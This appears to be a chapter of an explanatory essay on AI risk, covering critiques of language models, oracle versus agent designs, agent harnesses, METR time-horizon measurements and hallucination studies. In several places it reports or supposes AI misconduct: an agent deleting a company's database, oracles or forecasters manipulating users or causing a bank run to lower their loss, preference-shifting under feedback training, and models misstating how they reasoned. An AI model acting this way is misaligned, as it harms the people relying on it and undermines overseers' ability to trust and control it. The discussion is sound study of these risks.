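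"Climbing towards NLU" illustrates this with a story about two people stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict one person's replies to the other. One day it cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. The octopus handles small talk well. When the woman on the other island describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because such replies have followed similar messages before. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't help.

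Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Their story turned out to be a poor forecast of what models would be able to say, because a current chatbot gives usable advice about bears. People have written far more about bears, sticks and weapons than ever passed through the octopus's cable. Bender and Koller could still insist that the chatbot doesn't know what a bear is, and they may be right, but the woman on the island could still use its advice.

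Their conclusion also applies only to systems trained purely to predict text. In another of their thought experiments, a model reads all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but never learns what any program does when it runs. Reinforcement learning now supplies much of what was missing, because a computer runs the model's code and rewards the model if the tests pass. This connects some of the model's text with consequences outside the text, though it doesn't give the model a speaker's intentions.

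Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has a different objection. Every token brings some risk that the answer will go wrong, and a model that writes from left to right can't take a token back. If the risk is e per token, the chance that an answer of n tokens has not gone wrong is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, that chance is 67 per cent after 400 tokens and 2 per cent after 4,000. LeCun therefore wants to build systems that learn how the world works and plan by predicting the effects of their actions.

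LeCun's formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. Models trained with reinforcement learning often go back and correct errors in their working. Writing out a chain of thought made DeepSeek-V4-Pro far better at competition problems, although the formula predicts that the extra tokens would make it less accurate. LeCun's worry is more convincing for actions, since an agent that has deleted a file may be unable to restore it.

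*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) traces some failures of planning to how models are trained rather than to the transformer design. In one task, several paths lead away from a starting point, and the model has to write out the one that reaches a given goal. The only hard part is the first step. But during training the model always sees the correct path so far, so it can get every token after the first step right by moving to the next point along. It learns this shortcut and never learns to choose the first step. Reinforcement learning avoids this shortcut because the model has to continue from its own first step, though it can learn only if it sometimes picks the right one.

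Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training examples and poorly on others. There is good evidence for this. Bender and Koller describe a test of reasoning about arguments on which BERT, an early Google language model, did surprisingly well. When researchers added negated versions of the examples, BERT's performance fell to chance, because it had been relying on words that gave away the answer. The rules of thumb that some models use for arithmetic are a similar weakness.

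But the limits have moved quickly. AGI Friday recently asked an old Llama model from Meta how many faces each half of a cube has after it is cut in two. The model answered three, while newer models get this right. Williamson admits that only two years ago he, like many others, predicted that mathematicians wouldn't get useful answers from language models. He writes that by 2026, most mathematicians had.

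Bender goes further in a lecture reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, saying that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and that users might as well ask a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers. Her claim is defensible if she means that a model has no commitment to the truth. It is wrong as a statement about accuracy, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved most of the problems in a mathematics competition, which a Magic 8 ball could not do.

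The sceptics have shown that language models can be unreliable in ways that their fluent answers hide. That is a good reason to doubt that a model could carry out a long and complicated plan, but an unreliable model can still do harm, like the one that deleted a company's database because it was stuck.

### Harm without understanding

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. The paper accepts something very close to the second premise, since it holds that a model combines words "without any reference to meaning", but it rejects the third. The phrase has nevertheless become a way of saying that language models are nothing to worry about.

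Bender and colleagues argued that people who read a text automatically imagine someone who wrote it and meant something by it, even when a machine produced it. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook's translation software had turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. A garbled translation might have made the police doubt the software, but this one read like a threat that somebody had written. Bender and colleagues also warned that extremists could use language models to fill message boards with posts from invented supporters, so that new recruits would feel they were among many like-minded people. Other researchers had already shown that GPT-3 could write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist.

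The software in these examples doesn't have to understand or want anything, because people supply the belief or the bad intention. The same would be true of a Blockhead with a working recipe for nerve gas in its memory. The paper adds that nobody need be accountable for the truth of machine-made text. If a newspaper prints a false accusation, the victim can sue its editor, but a model's text can enter a public argument without anyone being responsible for it.

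The argument from mechanism also depends on an ambiguity in the words "understand" and "want". If understanding means grasping what a speaker intends, and wanting means feeling a desire, language models may well do neither. But a system could cause great harm without understanding or wanting in this sense, just as Deep Blue could win at chess without any desire to win. The words can also describe behaviour, such as using information correctly and continuing to work towards a result despite obstacles. A serious loss of control probably requires abilities like these. Experiments can test whether models have them, and a model that chooses a rhyme before writing the line is already planning in a modest way. The argument works only if each word has the same meaning in the second and third premises, and neither meaning makes both premises clearly true.

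### Models that nobody designed

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite conclusion from how models work. They stress that companies grow AI models rather than design them. Engineers write the training program, but training sets the model's billions of parameters, which nobody chose and nobody can read like ordinary code. If a model has learned to pursue something its makers didn't intend, they can't fix it by correcting a faulty line of code.

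This description is accurate, and it is a reason for concern. For example, fine-tuning on bad advice about cars unexpectedly produced models that recommended bank robbery. Alexander makes a similar point by comparing training with evolution, which selected human brains for reproduction, although some people became celibate monks. Those monks are harmless, however, and the unintended tendencies that training can give a model may also be too weak, brief or trivial to threaten anyone. People also grew wheat and bred dogs for thousands of years without designing their genes, and learned from experience which kinds were safe. Companies replace their models after months, so they have much less experience to rely on. That lack of experience is a strong reason to test models, but it doesn't make catastrophe likely.

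Someone can argue that AI is dangerous without mentioning how language models work. According to *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger*, AI will probably change life faster than anything else in the history of our species. Rapid change is hard to steer when powerful countries and companies want different things, so the result could be very bad for people. This argument applies equally well to diffusion models, or to a design that nobody has invented yet. However, it depends almost entirely on the prediction of extremely rapid change, and even if that prediction is right, the argument shows only that a bad outcome is possible.

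A company can run the same model behind a chat page or in an agent that has the password to a hospital's patient records. Only the agent can delete the records, and nobody could tell that from how the model predicts the next word.

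## From answering questions to taking actions

If the danger to the hospital comes from the password, one precaution is to build systems that only answer questions and leave every action to people. Researchers discussed this idea well before ChatGPT and disagreed about how much safety it would provide.

### Oracles and tools

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) summarises the discussion. People can keep an oracle on an isolated computer, and they can sometimes check its answer easily even if they could never have found it themselves. For example, anyone can confirm that 11 and 13 are factors of 143 by multiplying them. But an oracle built to get as many answers right as possible might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or use its answers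 to make the world simpler and easier to predict. Even an oracle that worked perfectly would help a user who was planning a crime.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had made a different proposal in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety group. The relevant part, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, takes Google Maps as its model. Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. Tricking the driver would serve no purpose, and the driver can always go another way. In Karnofsky's definitions, quoted in *Tools versus agents*, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity. The tool then explains the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action.

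Suppose someone asks a language model how to prevent human suffering, and it produces two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. A person reading them will reject the plan to kill everybody, but an agent acts without a person checking its plan first.

This protection is only as good as the reader's understanding of the plan. A reader can easily reject a plan to kill everybody, but a plan for running a power grid could have thousands of steps to check. Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's objection that the tool's summary might leave out a drawback that matters to people, or describe the plan in the most attractive way. Readers also check less as they come to trust a tool. Karnofsky also assumed that the tool could show its reasoning, as a map shows a route. Language models fit that assumption badly, because a model can say it added numbers by the method taught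 in school when it used a different one.

### Why tools turn into agents

Gwern's first objection is that few people will be content with tools. People ask for the best route because they want to arrive, or which share to buy because they want to make money. Relying on a person to check and carry out the advice also slows the process down. If that person takes half the time a trading system needs for each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed.

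In "advanced chess", people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. From about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because their human opponent made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern gives more weight to a second objection, that acting makes a system better at answering. A system that can choose what to look up, which experiment to run and how long to calculate will learn more than one that has to work with whatever it receives. DeepSeek found this on a small scale when repeated searches gave better answers than a single search. Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as capable as the best tool, since an agent can always limit itself to talking. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, but people worry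 that agents won't learn this.

The essay's forecast of the market has held up well. Chat services that could only produce text in early 2023 now search the web, run code and edit files. But the forecast is about what customers want, and Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters can slow the change. For example, a pharmacist still needs a doctor's signature for many drugs because governments decided that the signature was worth the delay.

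### Forecasts that change what they forecast

An answer can also affect events through the people who believe it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions "performative" when they influence the outcome they predict. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that a customer is likely to default on a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast of congestion on a road can make congestion less likely, because drivers avoid the road.

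The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that this effect made accurate public forecasts of the economy impossible. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later history of the subject, describes how three other scholars answered him by showing that an accurate forecast exists as long as the outcome changes with the forecast without sudden jumps. Suppose that announcing a risk of 0 per cent leads to a true risk above 0, and announcing 100 per cent leads to one below 100. Somewhere in between, the announced risk and the true risk must be equal.

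They can be equal at several points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI announces the chance of a bank run, in which so many customers withdraw their money at once that the bank may be unable to pay them. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw theirs. With simplified numbers, suppose that announcing 20 per cent produces a true risk of 20 per cent, while announcing 95 per cent frightens enough people to produce a true risk of 95 per cent. Both forecasts are accurate, but they don't get the same score. The expected loss, using the logarithmic formula from pretraining, is:

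- for 20 per cent, −(0.2 × log 0.2 + 0.8 × log 0.8) = 0.50
- for 95 per cent, −(0.95 × log 0.95 + 0.05 × log 0.05) = 0.20

The second forecast has the lower loss because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. If the AI's makers reward it for a low loss, it earns more reward by making the announcement that ruins the bank, because the formula doesn't include the savers' money. In the original example, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all accurate, and the loss is the same at 10 and 90, so the loss gives the AI no reason to prefer a sound bank to a bank run.

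The forecast with the lowest loss may be inaccurate. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. If the coin's chance of landing heads is 60 per cent plus a fifth of the chance a forecaster announces, a forecast of 75 per cent is accurate, since 60 plus 15 is 75. A forecast of 83 per cent produces a true chance of about 77 per cent, so it is six points too high. Yet the expected squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183, because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable.

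Oesterheld and colleagues found in simulations that the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 per cent. They proved that a well-chosen scoring formula can make such errors as small as desired when there are two possible outcomes, but not when there are three or more. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also gives formulas for yes-or-no questions that remove the reward for manipulation, in a model that includes audits of the forecaster.

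However, accuracy alone is too weak a standard. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however strongly the predictions affect them, but adds that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, if a newspaper announces a 95 per cent chance of a bank run and the announcement causes one, the forecast was accurate but harmful.

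### Training that would reward a bank run

Pretraining gives a model no such reward, because people wrote the text before the model predicted it. If the next word on a web page is "Lyon", assigning a high probability to "Paris" doesn't change the page. Training can lower the loss only by making the model predict the page better. A pretrained model could still write an alarming forecast by imitating a journalist, and readers could still panic, but training wouldn't have rewarded the model for causing panic.

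Suppose a newspaper instead trained its AI on events that happened after publication. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that the result would depend on the training method. Ordinary gradient descent treats each outcome as fixed and moves the forecast towards it. The forecast would typically settle at 20 or 95 per cent, whichever it started near, because nothing in this method pushes it towards the one with the lower loss. Reinforcement learning would try both announcements and make the 95 per cent announcement more likely, because it scored better on average.

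Adding a second round of selection can have the same effect. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave a program two random numbers to predict. Both averaged zero, so zero was the best guess. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them made the other perfectly predictable in the next round. With ordinary training, the program learned to guess zero. The researchers then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. This often produced programs that guessed above 0.5, although the loss formula hadn't changed.

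They also simulated a news service that recommends articles, where the same kind of selection made readers' interests shift earlier, faster and further. Moving the copies between separate environments, so that none could benefit from changes it had caused, solved the problem in the number test but not in the news simulation.

Chat models also go through a lot of reinforcement learning, so the reassurance about pretraining applies only to the first stage of their training. Rewarding the right answer to a mathematics problem is harmless in this respect, because the model's answer can't change the solution. Rewarding approval is riskier because, as Krueger and colleagues point out, a system trained on human feedback could improve its score by making people's preferences easier to satisfy.

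A system rewarded for influence won't necessarily learn to exert it, because the necessary behaviour may be too hard to find. The bank-run forecaster, for example, would need a large audience and some ability to predict how savers would react. All the evidence for this problem comes from proofs and small simulations, which don't show how often it would arise in a commercial chatbot.

### A scientist that never acts

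Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, wants to build a question-answering system that avoids these incentives. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the design, called Scientist AI. One part would propose theories to explain the data and estimate how probable each theory is. The other would use those theories to answer questions and attach probabilities to its answers.

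Pretraining teaches a language model to continue a sentence such as "The bank is sound" the way people usually would. Scientist AI would treat the sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it. It would then estimate separately whether the bank is sound and why the writer might have said so. A director of the bank, for example, has reasons to write the sentence whether or not it is true.

Bengio and colleagues would train the system on fixed data and give it no lasting memory of its dealings with the world. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, they would ask it about an imaginary world in which it doesn't exist or its answers have no effect. The newspaper's AI would then estimate how likely a bank run would be if nobody read its forecast. This removes any reward for causing the run, but people react to the figure once the newspaper prints it. An answer that is correct for the imaginary world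 could therefore be wrong for the real one.

The group admits that some of the dangers of agents could return if users asked Scientist AI for plans of action. It also intends the system partly as a guard for agents that other people build, so even this group expects agents to exist. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if that probability was too high. The proposal is a research plan supported by arguments. Gwern's first objection also applies to it, since a company that sells a cautious adviser has to compete with one that sells a system that does the job.

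### The agent loop

Most companies instead run their models in a harness that carries out requests. A small job is enough to show how the loop works.

Someone who keeps three recipes on a computer might ask a model which one needs the most eggs. The harness gives the model two tools, one for listing the files in a folder and one for opening a file. The prompt contains the question and descriptions of both tools.

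1. The model writes `list_files("recipes")`. The harness recognises the format, looks in the folder and adds four names to the prompt: cake, pancakes, quiche and quiche-copy.
2. The program runs the model again on the longer prompt. The model now requests the cake recipe, and the harness adds its text, which includes three eggs.
3. The model requests the pancake recipe, which needs two eggs.
4. The model requests the quiche recipe, but the file is damaged, so the harness adds an error message instead.
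5. The model requests quiche-copy. This file opens, and the recipe needs five eggs.
6. The model writes "The quiche, with five eggs." This contains no request, so the harness shows it to the user and stops.

The model produced each of its words by the same process that produced "Paris", and its parameters never changed. No programmer had written an instruction for a damaged quiche file. The error message became part of the prompt, and a request for the copy was a likely continuation of that prompt. A model that writes its whole answer in one go can't respond to events in this way.

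With only these two tools, the model couldn't delete a recipe, whatever it wrote. A harness with more powerful tools can require the user's approval for certain actions, although users who get dozens of requests an hour may stop reading them. When an agent does something nobody requested, the cause can therefore be the model, the permissions, or both.

### Working text, notes and teams of agents

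A chain of thought lets the model write down a plan between requests. For example, after the error message, it could write that the copy probably contains the same recipe, so it should try the copy before reporting a problem. This text stays in the prompt while the model works, so the model can follow or correct the plan in later requests.

A long task eventually fills the context window. The harness can then have the model summarise its progress or save notes in a file, and put that text into a fresh prompt. This lets an agent continue a job for days, even though the model keeps no memory between prompts. Mistakes also last longer, because a wrong note goes into every later prompt.

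A harness can also run several agents at once. One model divides the job into parts and writes instructions for each. The harness starts a separate run for each part, with its own prompt, and returns the results as text. Some agents can check the others' work, but if they all use the same model, they may overlook the same errors.

Anthropic gave an example when it released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an engineer asked the model to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 agents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days. The resulting system starts up on a laptop and has windows, a login screen and drivers for the keyboard and network.

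If all 1,000 agents ran the whole time, they did about 22 years of continuous work in total. This is a company's account of one experiment with its own product, and a prototype that starts up may still have many faults. Such a team would also be hard to supervise. If each agent wrote just one page of working text a day, the engineer would have had 8,000 pages to read.

### How long a task agents can complete

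METR, a research group in Berkeley that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of what agents can do and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then gives a model in a harness six attempts at each task and fits a curve relating task length to the chance of success. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time.

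The horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long an agent can run unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

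Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for some well-known models:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, but the growth is much too large to be noise. Since GPT-4, the horizon has doubled about every five and a half months if the true figure is 5 hours, or about every three and a half months if it is 66 hours.

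METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. In January it increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026), but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger collection as nearly saturated. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts the model's horizon at roughly 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so this result shows that the model can do long tasks but not what its limit is.

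A success rate of 50 per cent is also far too low for most jobs. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 on an earlier set of tasks, the 50 per cent horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes. A 99 per cent horizon would be the most useful figure for someone who wants to rely on an agent, but METR doesn't publish one because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short. However, 50 per cent may be enough for an attacker who can try again after every failure.

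Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers or endanger humanity. He objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people and that its tasks are artificial. A computer can score every task, no other agents interfere, and few tasks penalize mistakes heavily. METR acknowledges most of these differences from ordinary work and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. It also says that its times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who already knows the project. Witkin is right that a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do an employee's work for a day and a half. But he goes too far in dismissing the measure almost entirely, since a model that could handle only four-minute programming tasks in 2023 had fewer ways to do damage on a computer than one with a 12-hour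 horizon.

Agents do less well on a newer METR measure, which compares what people and agents have to spend to achieve the same improvement. The test was a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which volunteers had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spent roughly $2,500 worth of work on each further 1 per cent of speed, a figure METR calls very uncertain. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per attempt. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent. Agents were cheaper than people only for budgets of $3,300 at most, and some models were never cheaper.

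Those models are no longer the strongest. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The gaps that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports imply 62 points for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 61 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Anthropic also offers Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model without some of the safeguards against misuse, to organisations that apply to use it in computer security or biomedicine.

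Some of the actions are now physical. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's description of robots solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap under Fable 5.2's control.

Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1.

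## False answers and the harm they do

A chatbot with no tools can still do harm by giving a false answer to someone who believes it. When a model presents a false statement as fact, researchers call it a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different date in each of three attempts, none in the autumn, when he was born.

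A model can easily learn the form of such an answer, because many texts have a date after the word "birthday". The date itself follows no pattern, so pretraining can teach a model to write a date there without teaching it the right one. The sentence is just as fluent when the date is wrong.

### Writing a true statement and recognising one

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a proof by comparing two tasks, writing a valid statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the judging. It counts a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above a threshold, which is one divided by the number of possible false statements. The test consists half of true statements and half of false ones picked at random. The group proves that:

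share of false statements written ≥ 2 × share misjudged − (number of valid answers ÷ number of false answers) − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between how often statements above the threshold appear in the model's output and how often they appear in the training text. Pretraining keeps δ small because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

Suppose a person's birthday does not appear in the model's training data. One date is right and 364 are wrong, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as false. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half the test. With δ at zero, the formula gives 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7 per cent.

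The model could avoid the error by writing "I don't know", but people who write about a birthday usually know it, so the training text contains few examples of that answer. Kalai and colleagues stress that only base models have to hallucinate. For example, a program with a calculator and a list of stored answers would have limited use, but it could avoid making anything up by saying "I don't know" to every other question.

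The proof covers any model that learns to match the text people write, even if it doesn't predict one token at a time, so a diffusion model would have the same problem.

### Facts that appear once

The group also works out how many errors to expect on facts without a pattern. Suppose the training text states people's birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. A base model will then get about 20 per cent of birthday questions wrong, if the questions cover the same mix of people as the text.

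The model may well remember the birthdays it read only once, but their number indicates how many birthdays the text leaves out. If a reader came to one of these statements last, it would be new to them. One statement in five occurs only once, so there is roughly a one-in-five chance that the next person to come up is someone whose birthday the model has never read. Alan Turing used the same reasoning to estimate the probability of things that had not yet turned up in a sample. The exact theorem makes small deductions for lucky guesses and chance variation, which lower the guaranteed error rate in this example to about 18 per cent.

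Large models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often in their training data. They are more likely to get the citation of a minor court ruling wrong because, like a birthday mentioned only in an obituary, it appears there much less often.

These proofs assume that the training text contains no errors. Real training text does contain errors, so real models can also repeat popular mistakes. An earlier version of the theory did not distinguish truth from what the training text contained. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, under that version a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinated whenever it wrote something Wikipedia didn't contain, even if it was true.

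### Tests that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual marking schemes discourage it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none.

If a wrong answer costs three points, the same guess is worth 0.1 − 0.9 × 3, or −2.6. Guessing breaks even at 75 per cent confidence, because 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 is zero. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of t. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75 per cent, but its own formula gives 3.)

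Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. For the other 40, one outputs "I don't know", while the other outputs guesses, four of which are right.

| | Right | Wrong | Score if errors are free | Score if an error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that admits ignorance | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Model that guesses | 64 | 36 | 64 | −44 |

Ordinary leaderboards favor models that guess. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives only partial credit. They propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in each question's instructions, as some school and university entrance exams do.

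The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from marking. The paper reports no experiment in which changing the marking stopped a model from making things up. Still, the same incentive to guess exists in training. Under the scoring that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, a model that gave up could never score better than one that guessed. Training on human preferences also pushes models towards answers that please the user.

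### Whether errors compound

According to Yann LeCun's formula for left-to-right models, a 1,000-token answer with 99.9 per cent accuracy per token has only a 37 per cent chance of containing no errors (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one place doesn't change the chance of a mistake elsewhere.

In real answers, errors tend to cluster. A model with little information about a small town may get its founder, its age and its population wrong, and once it has written a wrong date, it is likely to add details that fit that date. An answer about Paris may contain no errors. Suppose one answer in ten has ten errors and the others have none. The average is still one error per 1,000 tokens, but 90 per cent of the answers are flawless. LeCun's formula then overestimates the errors in most answers and underestimates them in the bad ones.

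Correcting errors also raises the share of flawless answers. If a model makes one error per 1,000 tokens but fixes nine in ten before it finishes, one error remains per 10,000 tokens. Even if the remaining errors are independent, 90 per cent of its 1,000-token answers are flawless. At 10,000 tokens the share falls back to 37 per cent, so LeCun's argument still has some force for long tasks.

An outside check helps more when a program can reliably tell whether an attempt worked, as tests often can for computer code. A model that succeeds 37 per cent of the time has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and the program can pick out the success. This calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but a model that has learned a popular mistake will probably make it in all ten. Repeating a question is therefore better at exposing guesses, like the three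 different birthdays, than firmly learned errors.

### Current rates, with and without search

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* contrasts the results of HalluHard, a test by researchers in Switzerland and Germany, with the claim by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that language models no longer hallucinate. The test has 950 opening questions about court cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions after each one.

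| | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 60% | about 30% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |

These are specialist questions, so the rates don't apply to simple ones such as what the capital of France is. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since. On the research questions, search cut the rate at which Opus 4.5 gave faulty references from 38.6 to 7 per cent. It also cut the rate at which the source didn't support the claim from 83.9 to 29.5 per cent, so a link to a real page was still a poor guarantee that the page contained the claim.

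Specialised products have the same weakness. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, in which legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Search can also lead a model to a false page. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about false claims circulating online, and some repeated the claims even after Full Fact had published a correction.

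An answer can also be inadequate without containing anything invented. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* describes a test of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, whose answers tended to be incomplete, lack context or have weak sources. Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026) reports that major models failed to give a correct answer to financial questions in 57 per cent of cases. These tests differ too much in their questions and standards for any single figure to describe chatbots in general.

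### Invented cases in court

Courts provide the best record of harm because judges write down what they find. The lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a case that doesn't exist. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions, about 90 per cent from 2025. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported 1,600 from 35 countries by June 2026, including 1,116 from the United States. Ott's *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work* (2026) reported that the total had passed 2,000 by late October.

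Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of new cases fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. This may be because lawyers are checking more, or because judges have stopped writing about an offence that no longer surprises them.

Charlotin told AFP that legal citations always have the same format, which makes convincing fakes easy to produce. In a Louisiana case from May 2026, a clerk caught invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more false or misrepresented quotations, fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found fines in about 19 per cent of incidents, and most of the American fines were below $5,000.

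Many of the people who cite invented cases in court have no lawyer. In *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, the barrister Matthew Lee traced 38 British decisions, of which 21 involved people representing themselves and 10 involved lawyers. He quotes a senior judge, Dame Victoria Sharp, who sees a real risk of injustice but adds that "at least such problems can be spotted". An opposing lawyer has good reason to look up a suspicious case and can check whether it exists.

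This protection is weaker when the error comes from the court itself. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an order by a federal judge in Mississippi that blocked a state law on teaching about diversity. The order cited an appeal decision that didn't exist, quoted invented passages of the law and attributed statements to fictitious people. Someone spotted the errors only after the court had issued the order. The judge said a law clerk had used an AI tool, and he called the errors clerical. In October 2026 an appeal court threw out his later injunction and gave the case to another judge.

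Two thousand decisions are a tiny share of the millions of cases that courts hear. But the database contains only errors that somebody caught, so it can't be used to work out how often such errors occur.

### News answers

The largest study of AI assistants' answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent.

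The 45 per cent figure includes problems other than false statements. About accuracy specifically, 20 per cent of the answers had significant problems. The most common problem was sourcing, at 31 per cent, which included missing links and links to pages that didn't support the claim. Gemini had a significant problem in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, while the other three ranged from 30 to 37 per cent. In one answer, Gemini used a joke from a satirical radio programme as evidence about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute.

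The assistants did worst on stories that were changing quickly. Of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, 47 per cent had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 9 per cent of those about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

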